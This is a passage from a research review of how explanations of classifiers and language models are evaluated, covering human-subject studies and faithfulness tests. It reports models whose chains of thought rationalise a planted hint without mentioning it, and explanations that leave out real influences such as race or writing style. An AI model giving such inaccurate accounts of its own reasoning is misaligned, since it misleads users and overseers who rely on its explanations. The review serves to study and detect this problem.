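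People can also prefer explanations that don't measurably improve their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had crowd workers label reviews with the help of a classifier. LIME chose the highlighted phrases for some workers, and one of the researchers picked convincing phrases by hand for others. Workers found the hand-picked highlights more useful, but did not label the reviews significantly more accurately with them (*p* = 0.19 for beer reviews and 0.43 for book reviews).

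Another way to test people's judgement is to ask them which of two classifiers is better. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained two networks to label product reviews as positive or negative. They stopped training one early, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the other. Crowd workers saw a review that both networks had labelled the same way, with the words most important to each network highlighted, and said which network seemed more reasonable. They scored 1 for confidently choosing the better network and −1 for confidently choosing the worse one.

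The best of the seven attribution methods averaged 0.07, and randomly chosen words averaged 0.02, so people could not tell from the highlights which network was worse. In this task, they tended to prefer whichever explanation highlighted more passages. Some also gave lower ratings to fragments that ran from the end of one sentence into the next. These are reasonable ways to judge a piece of text, but they have little to do with the classifier's quality.

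### Predicting the model

Predicting a model's output is a stricter test, but people can pass it without using the explanation. They get better with practice, and they can often guess the model's label from the correct one. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to prevent this. Participants predicted the same outputs twice, first without explanations and then with them. The model's right and wrong predictions were equally common, so always naming the correct label would have been no better than guessing.

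In half of the experiment, participants studied 16 explained examples, then predicted the labels of new inputs from memory. In the other half, they saw an explained input next to an altered version and predicted the label of the altered one. Altogether, 32 students gave 2,166 answers about two classifiers. One labelled film reviews, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to accuracy:

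| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's word or feature scores | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that usually guarantees the label | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| A series of edits that changes the label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Without explanations, accuracy was 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for income. The margins of error are about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's gain on the income data is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal pooled the two classifiers, similar examples also significantly improved accuracy on altered inputs, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

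The classifier labelled the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the rule method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. Readers then predicted the label of an altered version, which had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes. The rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for predicting the new label, which was negative. Across all the types of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

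Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is enough for a prediction from what is necessary for it. A sentence can do this easily, for example with the words "only because". So a sentence could help where a list of words did not, provided that whatever wrote it had information about what was enough and what was necessary.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reported much better results for word-based explanations, but their task was easier. Participants saw only the three highest-scoring words or phrases and guessed which class the text belonged to. On the same scale from −1 to 1, LIME averaged about 0.7 for both product reviews and scientific abstracts, while random words averaged below 0.1. LIME's words pointed to the predicted class almost as well when the prediction was wrong, so they evidently leak the label. The task did not test whether people could predict the label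 of a different text.

#### Written explanations by GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026) ran the most direct test of explanations written in sentences, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom often used language models. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second round, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, written either before or after that answer. The 50 questions came from the same dataset as Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no questions.

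Every question had seven follow-ups, each made in a different way. Three language models each wrote one freely. The other four came from controlled changes to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
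| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption changed | 36 | 40 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Quantity or similar word changed | 82 | 84 |
| Relevant facts added | 76 | 82 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points overall in Hong and Roth's study, and accuracy fell slightly on one kind of question, although they write that the improvement was consistent. They report 100 questions of each kind, so the largest gain amounts to six answers. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent puts the margin of error on the overall gain at about 5 points. The round with explanations always came second, so practice or a second look at the question may also have contributed to the gain.

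With explanations, the volunteers felt that they understood GPT-4 considerably better, but their predictions barely improved. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in their predictions was 3.21 without explanations and 4.38 with them.

The volunteers also wrote their reasons. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. One volunteer read about programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

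Follow-up questions that changed an assumption were the hardest, with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if somebody modified them to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned the different shapes and weights, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them. A reader can't tell which of these reasons mattered, so can't tell whether removing one would change the answer.

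Hong and Roth ran the same test with two language models as readers, and explanations appeared to help them far more than they helped people. Averaged over three explained models, the gain was about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because people always had to guess, while the language models could decline, which counted as a wrong answer. With GPT-4's chains of thought and the follow-ups GPT-4 had written, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, mainly because it attempted more questions. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

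GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same yes-or-no prediction as people on about 60% of the questions both answered, with or without explanations. For GPT-4.1, the average of Hong and Roth's figures for the seven kinds of question is about 57%. This agreement is weak, since two readers guessing at random would agree half the time. Chen and colleagues found closer agreement between GPT-4 and people, but that result evidently does not hold for every set of questions.

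### Doing the task with the model's help

Most people who use a classifier want to get the right answer, not to predict the classifier's output. An explanation can help them do that even if they learn nothing about the model from it. The experiments with CAGE and with sentence highlights had already tested whether explanations help people answer correctly.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had crowd workers answer a question, read an explanation that a language model had written for its own answer, and answer again. Five workers answered each question, and the majority decided. The questions were yes-or-no questions like those in Hong and Roth's experiment and multiple-choice questions about science, so both tasks were classification. The explanations came from GPT-3 and two T5 models. The table gives the results in per cent:

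| Workers' majority answer | Yes-or-no questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right after reading | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Wrong after reading | 35.0 | 54.9 |
| Right both times | 47.2 | 29.9 |

Joshi and colleagues count only the first row as useful and describe a large share of the second as misleading. But the second row combines workers whom the explanation misled with workers who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. The first row is also low partly because workers had already answered many questions correctly. They corrected at least a third of the yes-or-no questions they first got wrong (17.8 out of at most 52.8), and at least a fifth of such science questions. However, some people would have changed a wrong answer without reading anything, and the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

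Whether a model answered correctly had almost no association with whether its explanation helped (about 0.04 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). On the yes-or-no questions, a T5 model was the most accurate, with 67% right, but workers answered wrongly after 44% of its explanations, the largest share of any model. For GPT-3, which got 60% right, the share was 26%.

Even false explanations could lead people to the right answer. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, the model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement actually flourished in the 1920s, but workers who had been wrong changed their answer to "yes", which is correct. This explanation counts as a success in a test of whether people reach the right answer.

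#### Following advice, right or wrong

Many studies had reported that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all the studies they compared, the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87.0%. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their decisions. A persuasive explanation could do this without helping them tell good advice from bad.

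Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the classifier was about as accurate as people. It correctly labelled 84% of the beer and book reviews and answered 65% of a set of four-option questions from the US law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 per condition. Some worked alone, some saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. Workers earned more for correct answers and, in the review tasks, learned after each review whether they had been right.

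The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words. Highlights could not show how an argument worked in the law school questions, so one of the researchers wrote an argument of at most two sentences for each option, taking those for correct options from a preparation book and inventing those for wrong options in the same style.

Seeing the classifier's prediction and confidence made people more accurate, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the prediction and its confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the predicted option made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other.

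The law school result matters most for written explanations. Like CAGE's explanations, the arguments used nothing from the classifier except the option it had chosen. They justified that option without showing how the classifier reached it, and they still made people more likely to accept it. An equally convincing self-explanation could have the same effect whether or not it is faithful.

Explanations may have added so little partly because the confidence score already helped workers spot likely mistakes. On both sets of reviews, seven of the classifier's eight mistakes were among the 25 predictions it was least confident about, so a worker who was careful whenever confidence was low had little need for highlights.

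### Trust that the model has not earned

Fact-checking is a classification task in which a convincing mistake is particularly harmful. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check claims using either a language model's verdict and explanation or passages from a search engine. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues warn against using such explanations instead of reading the passages when a mistake would have serious consequences. Readers can check a verdict against the passages, but an explanation written to support the verdict may omit evidence against it.

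People may over-rely on a single answer without misjudging the whole system. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied what people believe about the abilities of systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. This task is broader than classification because some questions are open-ended.

The researchers gave the systems a fault that they could control. For half of the items, a system received the picture in greyscale, as if its camera had lost its colour, while participants always saw the picture in colour and didn't know about the change. Sieker and colleagues used only items that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. Of the 160 participants, 80 saw answers alone and 80 saw answers with explanations. They rated each system's abilities from 1 to 5 for each item. The table gives the mean ratings for the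 greyscale items, averaged over the four combinations of system and dataset:

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Some of these increases may be justified. The systems could still recognise shapes in greyscale, and an explanation that correctly mentions two spheres is evidence of this. But the rating for colours rose about as much as the others, when it should have stayed the same or fallen because the systems received no colour. Ratings stayed low with explanations, so people did notice the wrong answers, but they were less critical of every ability.

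The explanations themselves suggest why. The systems had learned to mention colours, so the fault left little trace in the text and readers could not have found it there. One system, given a greyscale picture of a park, answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could guess that trees are green without seeing their colour. This system had learned from explanations written by people. Another system, given a question that mentioned large yellow objects, claimed in its explanation that the picture contained a yellow cylinder. It had learned from explanations that a program had generated from descriptions of the scenes.

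Comparing the systems' explanations with the datasets' reference explanations would not have revealed the fault either. A common automatic measure of similarity gave nearly the same scores for colour and greyscale inputs, such as 0.76 and 0.74 for one system, although people rated the two at opposite ends of the scale. Joshi and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between an explanation's similarity to a human-written one and its usefulness to people.

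Explanations do not always increase trust. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people used a model that guesses ages from images, and highlighting parts of the image had no effect on their trust. The evidence about written explanations is more worrying, but only a few experiments have compared people's trust with and without them.

### When explanations expose mistakes

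Defenders of explanations can reply that a bad reason is often easier to spot than a bad answer. An applicant who is told that a loan system rejected them because of their postal code learns something that the rejection alone would not have revealed. The experiments give some support for this, under fairly specific conditions.

One condition is that the reader knows enough to recognise a poor reason. In an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, students with a scientific background had to classify paper abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. They saw only the classifier's probabilities and the phrases that counted most for and against its prediction, not the abstracts themselves. In one case, the classifier favoured physics with a probability of 0.48 and gave computer science only 0.07. Its phrases for physics included "derive policy gradients", a machine learning term.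 The student confidently and correctly chose computer science.

Such cases were not typical. The method that found these phrases passes the classifier's output score back through the network to the words. When the classifier was wrong, the students scored −0.26 on average with this method's phrases and −0.25 with random ones, on the scale from −1 to 1. The explanations improved their answers only when the classifier was right.

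The same students did a little better at comparing two classifiers, one of which was trained on a narrow range of topics, such as only quantum physics for the whole of physics. When both classifiers labelled an abstract correctly, students scored an average of 0.24 with phrases from the best method, −0.05 with random words and −0.16 with random phrases. The crowd workers who compared classifiers of product reviews had shown no such ability. The students' expertise may explain the difference, but the weaker classifier also had a different kind of fault, and a narrow vocabulary may be easier to see in a list of phrases.

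Explanations can also help when the classifier's mistake is obvious. On book reviews, unlike beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the predicted label made workers about 5% more accurate when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could label those reviews correctly on their own. They suspect that workers saw the classifier make clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Workers did report ignoring its help more often than in the other tasks. If Bansal and colleagues are right, the explanations worked because people could already do the task, and someone who needs the classifier's help would benefit less from them.

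Showing people arguments for more than one label could make them less inclined to accept the predicted label. Bansal and colleagues showed workers reasons for the two most likely labels whenever the classifier's confidence was low, and for the predicted label alone otherwise. As intended, workers agreed with the classifier less often when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate overall than with the confidence alone.

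### What "human-grounded" means for sentences

Doshi-Velez and Kim's term "human-grounded" means only that people took part in the evaluation and that the task was simplified. Experiments with written explanations have shown that people find them convincing, become more confident after reading them, and can use a clearly stated criterion. Some people also corrected their wrong answers after reading an explanation. An explanation can have any of these effects without being true of the model.

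The experiments do not show that people understand a classifier better from sentences than from word scores. Bansal and colleagues used highlights for reviews and sentences for law school questions, so the type of explanation changed along with the task. Hase and Bansal compared several types of explanation on the same tasks, but did not include written reasons. Hong and Roth tested written reasons on people, but not word scores.

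The experiments with people described here also lack a more basic control, a group of readers who see equally convincing explanations written by a different model for the tested model's answers. In a full comparison, one group would predict the tested model's answers to new inputs using its own explanations, a second would use the other model's explanations, and a third would have none. The results would show that readers had learned something specific to the tested model only if the first group predicted more accurately than the second. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models as readers, and explanations from a different model produced most of the improvement that the model's own explanations did.

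## Whether the sentence reports what produced the prediction

An explanation can convince people, and even help them make better decisions, when it misdescribes the model, so faithfulness needs to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees and suggest two ways to do it. One is to compare how faithful a method's explanations are across models and tasks, since the method might explain labels for film reviews accurately enough to be useful but fail on answers to questions. The other is to find out which kinds of input the method explains reliably.

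### Testing without an answer key

Researchers can't check an explanation against the model's true reasons, because no record of those reasons exists. They can print every step of the computation, but they can't translate billions of multiplications into a statement such as "the praise outweighed the complaint" and know that the translation is right. Parcalabescu and Frank write in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that nobody knows how seven billion parameters jointly produce one prediction, so people can't supply the correct explanations either.

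Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by checking something observable that should be true if it is. For example, if the praise in a review made the label positive, removing the praise should lower the probability of "positive". If the probability stays the same, the explanation is probably false. It may still be false if the probability falls, because the deleted words could have mattered for some other reason. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence against an explanation than passing it is in favour.

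Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, which they set out without defending them:

- *Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.* A method that gives different reasons for two models that always agree would then be unfaithful. But one spam filter could look up every message in an enormous table while another applied a rule, and the two could still agree on everything.
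- *A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.* Explanations of two nearly identical reviews with the same label should then also be similar.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.* This justifies deleting words one at a time, but it is false of the classifier that needs both "funny" and "moving".

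Explanations only approximate the computation, so a persistent researcher will always find an input for which a method's explanation is wrong. A method's failure rate is therefore more informative than a single failure.

Researchers can sometimes set up a test so that they already know a fact about the model. For example, Sieker and colleagues removed the colour from the pictures given to a system, so any explanation based on seeing a colour had to be wrong. Several of the tests below are also set up this way, usually by changing the input.

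### Noise and shared words

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested a T5 model that writes a label and then an explanation, as Narang and colleagues' system does. They reasoned that if closely connected processes produce the label and the explanation, a disturbance should affect both. If it badly degraded one and left the other intact, that would show the connection was weak.

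In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each input token and increased the noise's variance, *σ*², step by step. At each step they measured how often the predicted label was correct and how good the explanations were. They scored the explanations by another model's accuracy at naming the correct answer with them, minus its accuracy without them.

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model's answer without noise was "have fun", and its explanation was "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". At *σ*² = 10, the answer was the same, and the explanation was that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At *σ*² = 20, the model no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the first version of CommonsenseQA, accuracy also fell most steeply between *σ*² = 15 and 20, and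 the quality of the explanations was lowest at 20.

The model passed, but so would many unfaithful systems, because noise that makes the input unreadable ruins everything computed from it. Camburu and colleagues' system could pass even if its classifier and its text decoder used entirely different parts of the encoded input. The measure of quality is also questionable. Even without noise, the explanations lowered the other model's accuracy by about 6 points on this dataset. Because the noisy outputs often contained no usable prediction, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the other model's answers with the correct ones, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against.

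In a more specific test, Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the tokens that mattered most for the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them throughout the data, and trained a new model. If the explanations depended on the same tokens, this should make them worse than masking random tokens would. They then did the reverse, masking the tokens that mattered for the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the labels. On all three datasets, masking the important tokens did more damage than masking random ones in both directions.

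The label and the explanation therefore depend on overlapping parts of the input. But a person who had never seen the model would also need the words "hamburger" and "friends" to defend the answer "have fun". Wiegreffe and colleagues say both properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the tests may be easy to pass, because the researchers only loosely defined how similar the two reactions had to be.

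### Inserting a word that changes the prediction

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted a word into the input and checked whether the label changed. If it did, the word evidently mattered, so the explanation of the new label should mention it.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair "neutral". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label became "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit in the premise is black. But the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

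To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained another model to fill gaps in a text so that the text would fit a given label. They then requested a different label and tried four suggestions at each of four places in the input. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows the results of both searches together, as ranges over four designs of the explained system:

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Share of these with the word missing from the explanation | Share of all inputs |
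|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Choosing the sentence that violates common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

One of the four designs, like NILE, writes an explanation for every possible label before choosing a label. It did no better than the others, and no design was consistently the most faithful.

Atanasova and colleagues warn that these figures aren't estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because a longer search would find more words that change the label. The inserted word may also change the label indirectly. For example, "blue" might make the model give more weight to "tall", so an explanation about height would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues think that such cases are rare and that the explanation should mention the inserted word even then.

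The test also depends on finding the exact word in the explanation. "The suits are different colours" would correctly explain the new label but fail the test because it doesn't contain "blue". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, so this caused no errors with their models. But the test becomes less suitable as explanations become more abstract, and other researchers have built versions that change concepts instead of words.

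Another test in the same study turns the explanation into a new input. In one example, a model labelled a premise and hypothesis "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Atanasova and colleagues then made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. The model labelled this pair "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original label.

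Failing this test is weaker evidence, because even a good explanation often leaves out what the input already provides and has to be read with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained two models to answer commonsense questions. Both received the answer options and a human-written explanation, but only one received the question. Adding the question raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on the first version of the dataset and from 69% to 81% on the harder version.

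#### Using the size of the change

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out that a system could pass the inserted-word test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. They also point out that a word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the prediction and therefore count as important, while a word that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

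They measure the effect of an inserted word by how far all the probabilities move. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of label *c* before the insertion and *Q*(*c*) its probability afterwards, the effect is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

where the sum runs over all labels. Suppose someone inserts "utterly" before "unfulfilling" in the review of the suspense drama, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.82 to 0.47. The probability of "negative" rises from 0.18 to 0.53, so the distance is ½ · (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35. Siegel and colleagues repeat this for many insertions and calculate the correlation between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. A high correlation means that explanations tend to mention the words that mattered and leave out the ones that did not. Copying the whole input achieves nothing, because the copy mentions every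 word regardless of its effect.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The table gives results for the largest Llama 2 model, which wrote each explanation after its label:

| Dataset | Word changed the label but is missing from the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 29% | 0.41 |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 24% | 0.08 |
| Choosing the sentence that violates common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

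The explanations of commonsense questions score as the most faithful on the older measure, but the correlation shows that they contain almost no information about which words mattered. They are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention important and unimportant words about equally often. The model learned this style from 20 human-written examples in its prompt, so the result partly reflects those examples.

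Siegel and colleagues returned to the problem in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), testing 75 models from 13 families. They found that the correlation depends on what share of the inserted words change the prediction, which is a property of the test rather than the explanations. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its prediction and 20% of those that do not. If half of 100 inserted words change the prediction, the correlation between change and mention is 0.60. If only ten do, it is 0.41, although the model's explanations are no worse. This matters in practice because randomly chosen words rarely change a prediction.

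Their alternative treats the explanation as a classifier that sorts the inserted words into important and unimportant ones. They prompt the model for explanations of different lengths, from concise to comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of important words the explanations mention against the share of unimportant words they mention. The score is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to importance, and 1 if the explanations at some length mention every important word and no unimportant ones. The model in the example would score 0.80 in both situations.

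Larger and more capable models scored higher on all the measures that Siegel and colleagues considered. That doesn't necessarily mean that these models have more information about their own predictions. When the researchers changed "enjoy the field trip" to "exultantly enjoy the field trip", the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 switched from "neutral" to "contradiction" and mentioned the new word in its explanation. Anyone asked to defend that label would have mentioned the word too. If a model classifies sensibly, a sensible explanation of its prediction will often be the true one.

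Cases in which the true reason makes no sense are more revealing. The same model was given a premise about an older man sweeping the ground while somebody entered a building, and the hypothesis that the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was added before "building", that probability fell to 6.1% and the label changed to "entailment". The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That was just as true before the word was added, so it can't explain why the label changed.

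Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. Absurd causes such as greyish buildings may be rare in ordinary use, so a model could fail on them and still explain most real decisions well.

### Adding a misleading hint

Researchers can also add a hint about the answer to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the hint as either a remark such as "Suggested answer is (A)" or a series of worked examples in which the right answer is always A. The model writes a chain of thought and then answers. If the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the researchers call the chain of thought unfaithful.

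Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with a model asked whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and chooses 6. With a hint that the answer is 3, it writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. The second explanation contains an arithmetic mistake but no mention of the hint that caused it.

The test is good at exposing this kind of rationalisation, but its results are easy to misread. A model can pass by mentioning the hint or by ignoring it, and many reports combine the two:

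share passed = 1 − (share of answers changed by the hint) × (share of those that don't mention it)

When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the test on e-SNLI, GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed 100% of the time. It passed because the hints didn't change its answers, not because it reported its influences honestly.

An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. A doctor who diagnoses flu might cite fever and a cough without mentioning that a colleague suggested flu first. If the suggestion only made the doctor look for those symptoms, the stated reasons are still true. Similarly, a hint could lead a model to consider an option and then find an argument that really does affect its answer. How serious the omission is depends on what the reader wants to know. If the model would have answered differently without the hint, the explanation lacks the most important fact for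 a reader who is checking for undue influence.

Parcalabescu and Frank also raise the possibility that the model may not recognise the hint as an influence at all. In that case it would be unreasonable to expect the model to report it, though the explanation would still mislead the reader. Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. "The user suggests A" clearly does, but "A seems a natural choice" might not. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of methods because the test results depend on this decision. It cites several later studies that used such hints, including some on reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering.

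Hints become less useful for testing faithfulness as models improve, because they change fewer answers. Suppose a hint changes only 20 of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it in 10 of those 20. The estimate that the model mentions such hints half the time has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and think it also affects tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), in which the company acknowledged that it had no workable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness.

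But a model that ignores "Suggested answer is (A)" may still respond to less obvious influences that matter more, and leave them out of its explanations. Siegel and colleagues cite a study of eight advanced language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The study compared pairs of applications and found influences that were missing from the models' explanations. These included familiar influences, such as race and gender, and new ones, such as how formally the applicant wrote.

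### Damaging the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes. Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish this causal question from whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. An explanation written after the answer could still describe that reasoning accurately.

Parcalabescu and Frank describe four such tests, which Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023 because they thought that no single test would be conclusive:

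- *Early answering* cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer immediately.
- *Adding mistakes* puts an error into one step and has the model or a helper write the rest again.
- *Filler tokens* replaces the whole chain with meaningless symbols, such as dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning without changing its meaning and has the rest written again.

If the model relied on its chain of thought, its answer should change in the first three tests and stay the same in the last. For example, if a researcher changes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, it apparently didn't use the written calculation.

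However, a model can fail this test even if its chain of thought is faithful. A model that detects and corrects the wrong product is using its chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank also note that chains of thought improved accuracy only slightly in the original experiments. A model that can answer from the question alone may keep its answer when someone damages the chain, even if the chain describes how it would normally reason.

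A newer approach, which Sun and colleagues call parametric, changes the model's weights instead of the text. For each step in the chain of thought, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge in that step and then have it answer again. If the answer changes for two of five steps, the score is 0.4. This connects the text to knowledge inside the model, but only knowledge that the chain of thought mentions, so it can't reveal reasons that were left out.

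### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's method, CC-SHAP, uses the attribution method SHAP to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. It then compares the two sets of numbers, so nobody has to write a changed input.

If *φⱼ* is the Shapley value of token *j*, its share of the total is

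*rⱼ* = *φⱼ* / Σᵢ |*φᵢ*|

For an explanation, the method calculates these shares for each token the model writes and averages them. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

The table applies this to the suspense drama. The label's shares follow from the scores used earlier, and the shares for two possible explanations are invented:

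| | handsome | but | unfulfilling | suspense | drama | Similarity to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +0.53 | −0.03 | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.09 | |
| Explanation A | +0.50 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.99 |
| Explanation B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.60 | 0.20 |

Explanation B depends mostly on "drama", which contributed little to the label, so the method gives it a low score.

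Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 publicly available language models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. For explanations written after the label on e-SNLI, the average similarity ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so on this measure the models' labels and explanations depended on the input in largely unrelated ways. Versions trained for conversation usually scored higher than the original models, though not consistently in the Falcon family. The researchers found no clear relationship with size between 7 and 40 billion parameters, but Siegel and colleagues later found a clear improvement with size.

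Parcalabescu and Frank argue that similar contributions are necessary for faithfulness, but there seem to be exceptions. If the explanation "The word *unfulfilling* had no effect" is true, the word contributed nothing to the label, but a model has to use the word to write the sentence. CC-SHAP would count this difference against a true explanation. More generally, an explanation has to name people and things so that readers can follow it, even if the classifier hardly used them.

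A false explanation can also score well, because the method compares which words matter and not how they combine. The classifier that needs both "funny" and "moving" has the same Shapley values as the one that needs either. The explanations "both words were needed" and "either word was enough" also draw on the same two words, so a model could write the wrong one and get a high score.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

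According to Parcalabescu and Frank, none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which they call self-consistency. A model might compute its answers in one part of its network and its explanations in another, and the two could still be consistent. They compare the usual tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, hoping for a contradiction. If none appears, the officer may only have failed to ask the right question. Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP gets somewhat closer to examining the model's internal workings, but not close enough.

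A test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows how much consistency and faithfulness can differ. A language model first answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports another option. In a new session, the model answers the same question with the edited text. If it now chooses the other option, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows whatever text it receives would pass with any explanation, even one that someone else wrote. The study calls the procedure a self-consistency check.

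Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that most people who read an explanation want to know about behaviour. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, not which part of the network produced it. Mayne and colleagues take this view, defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption, two models with the same behaviour also have the same reasoning, so there would be nothing to find beyond behaviour.

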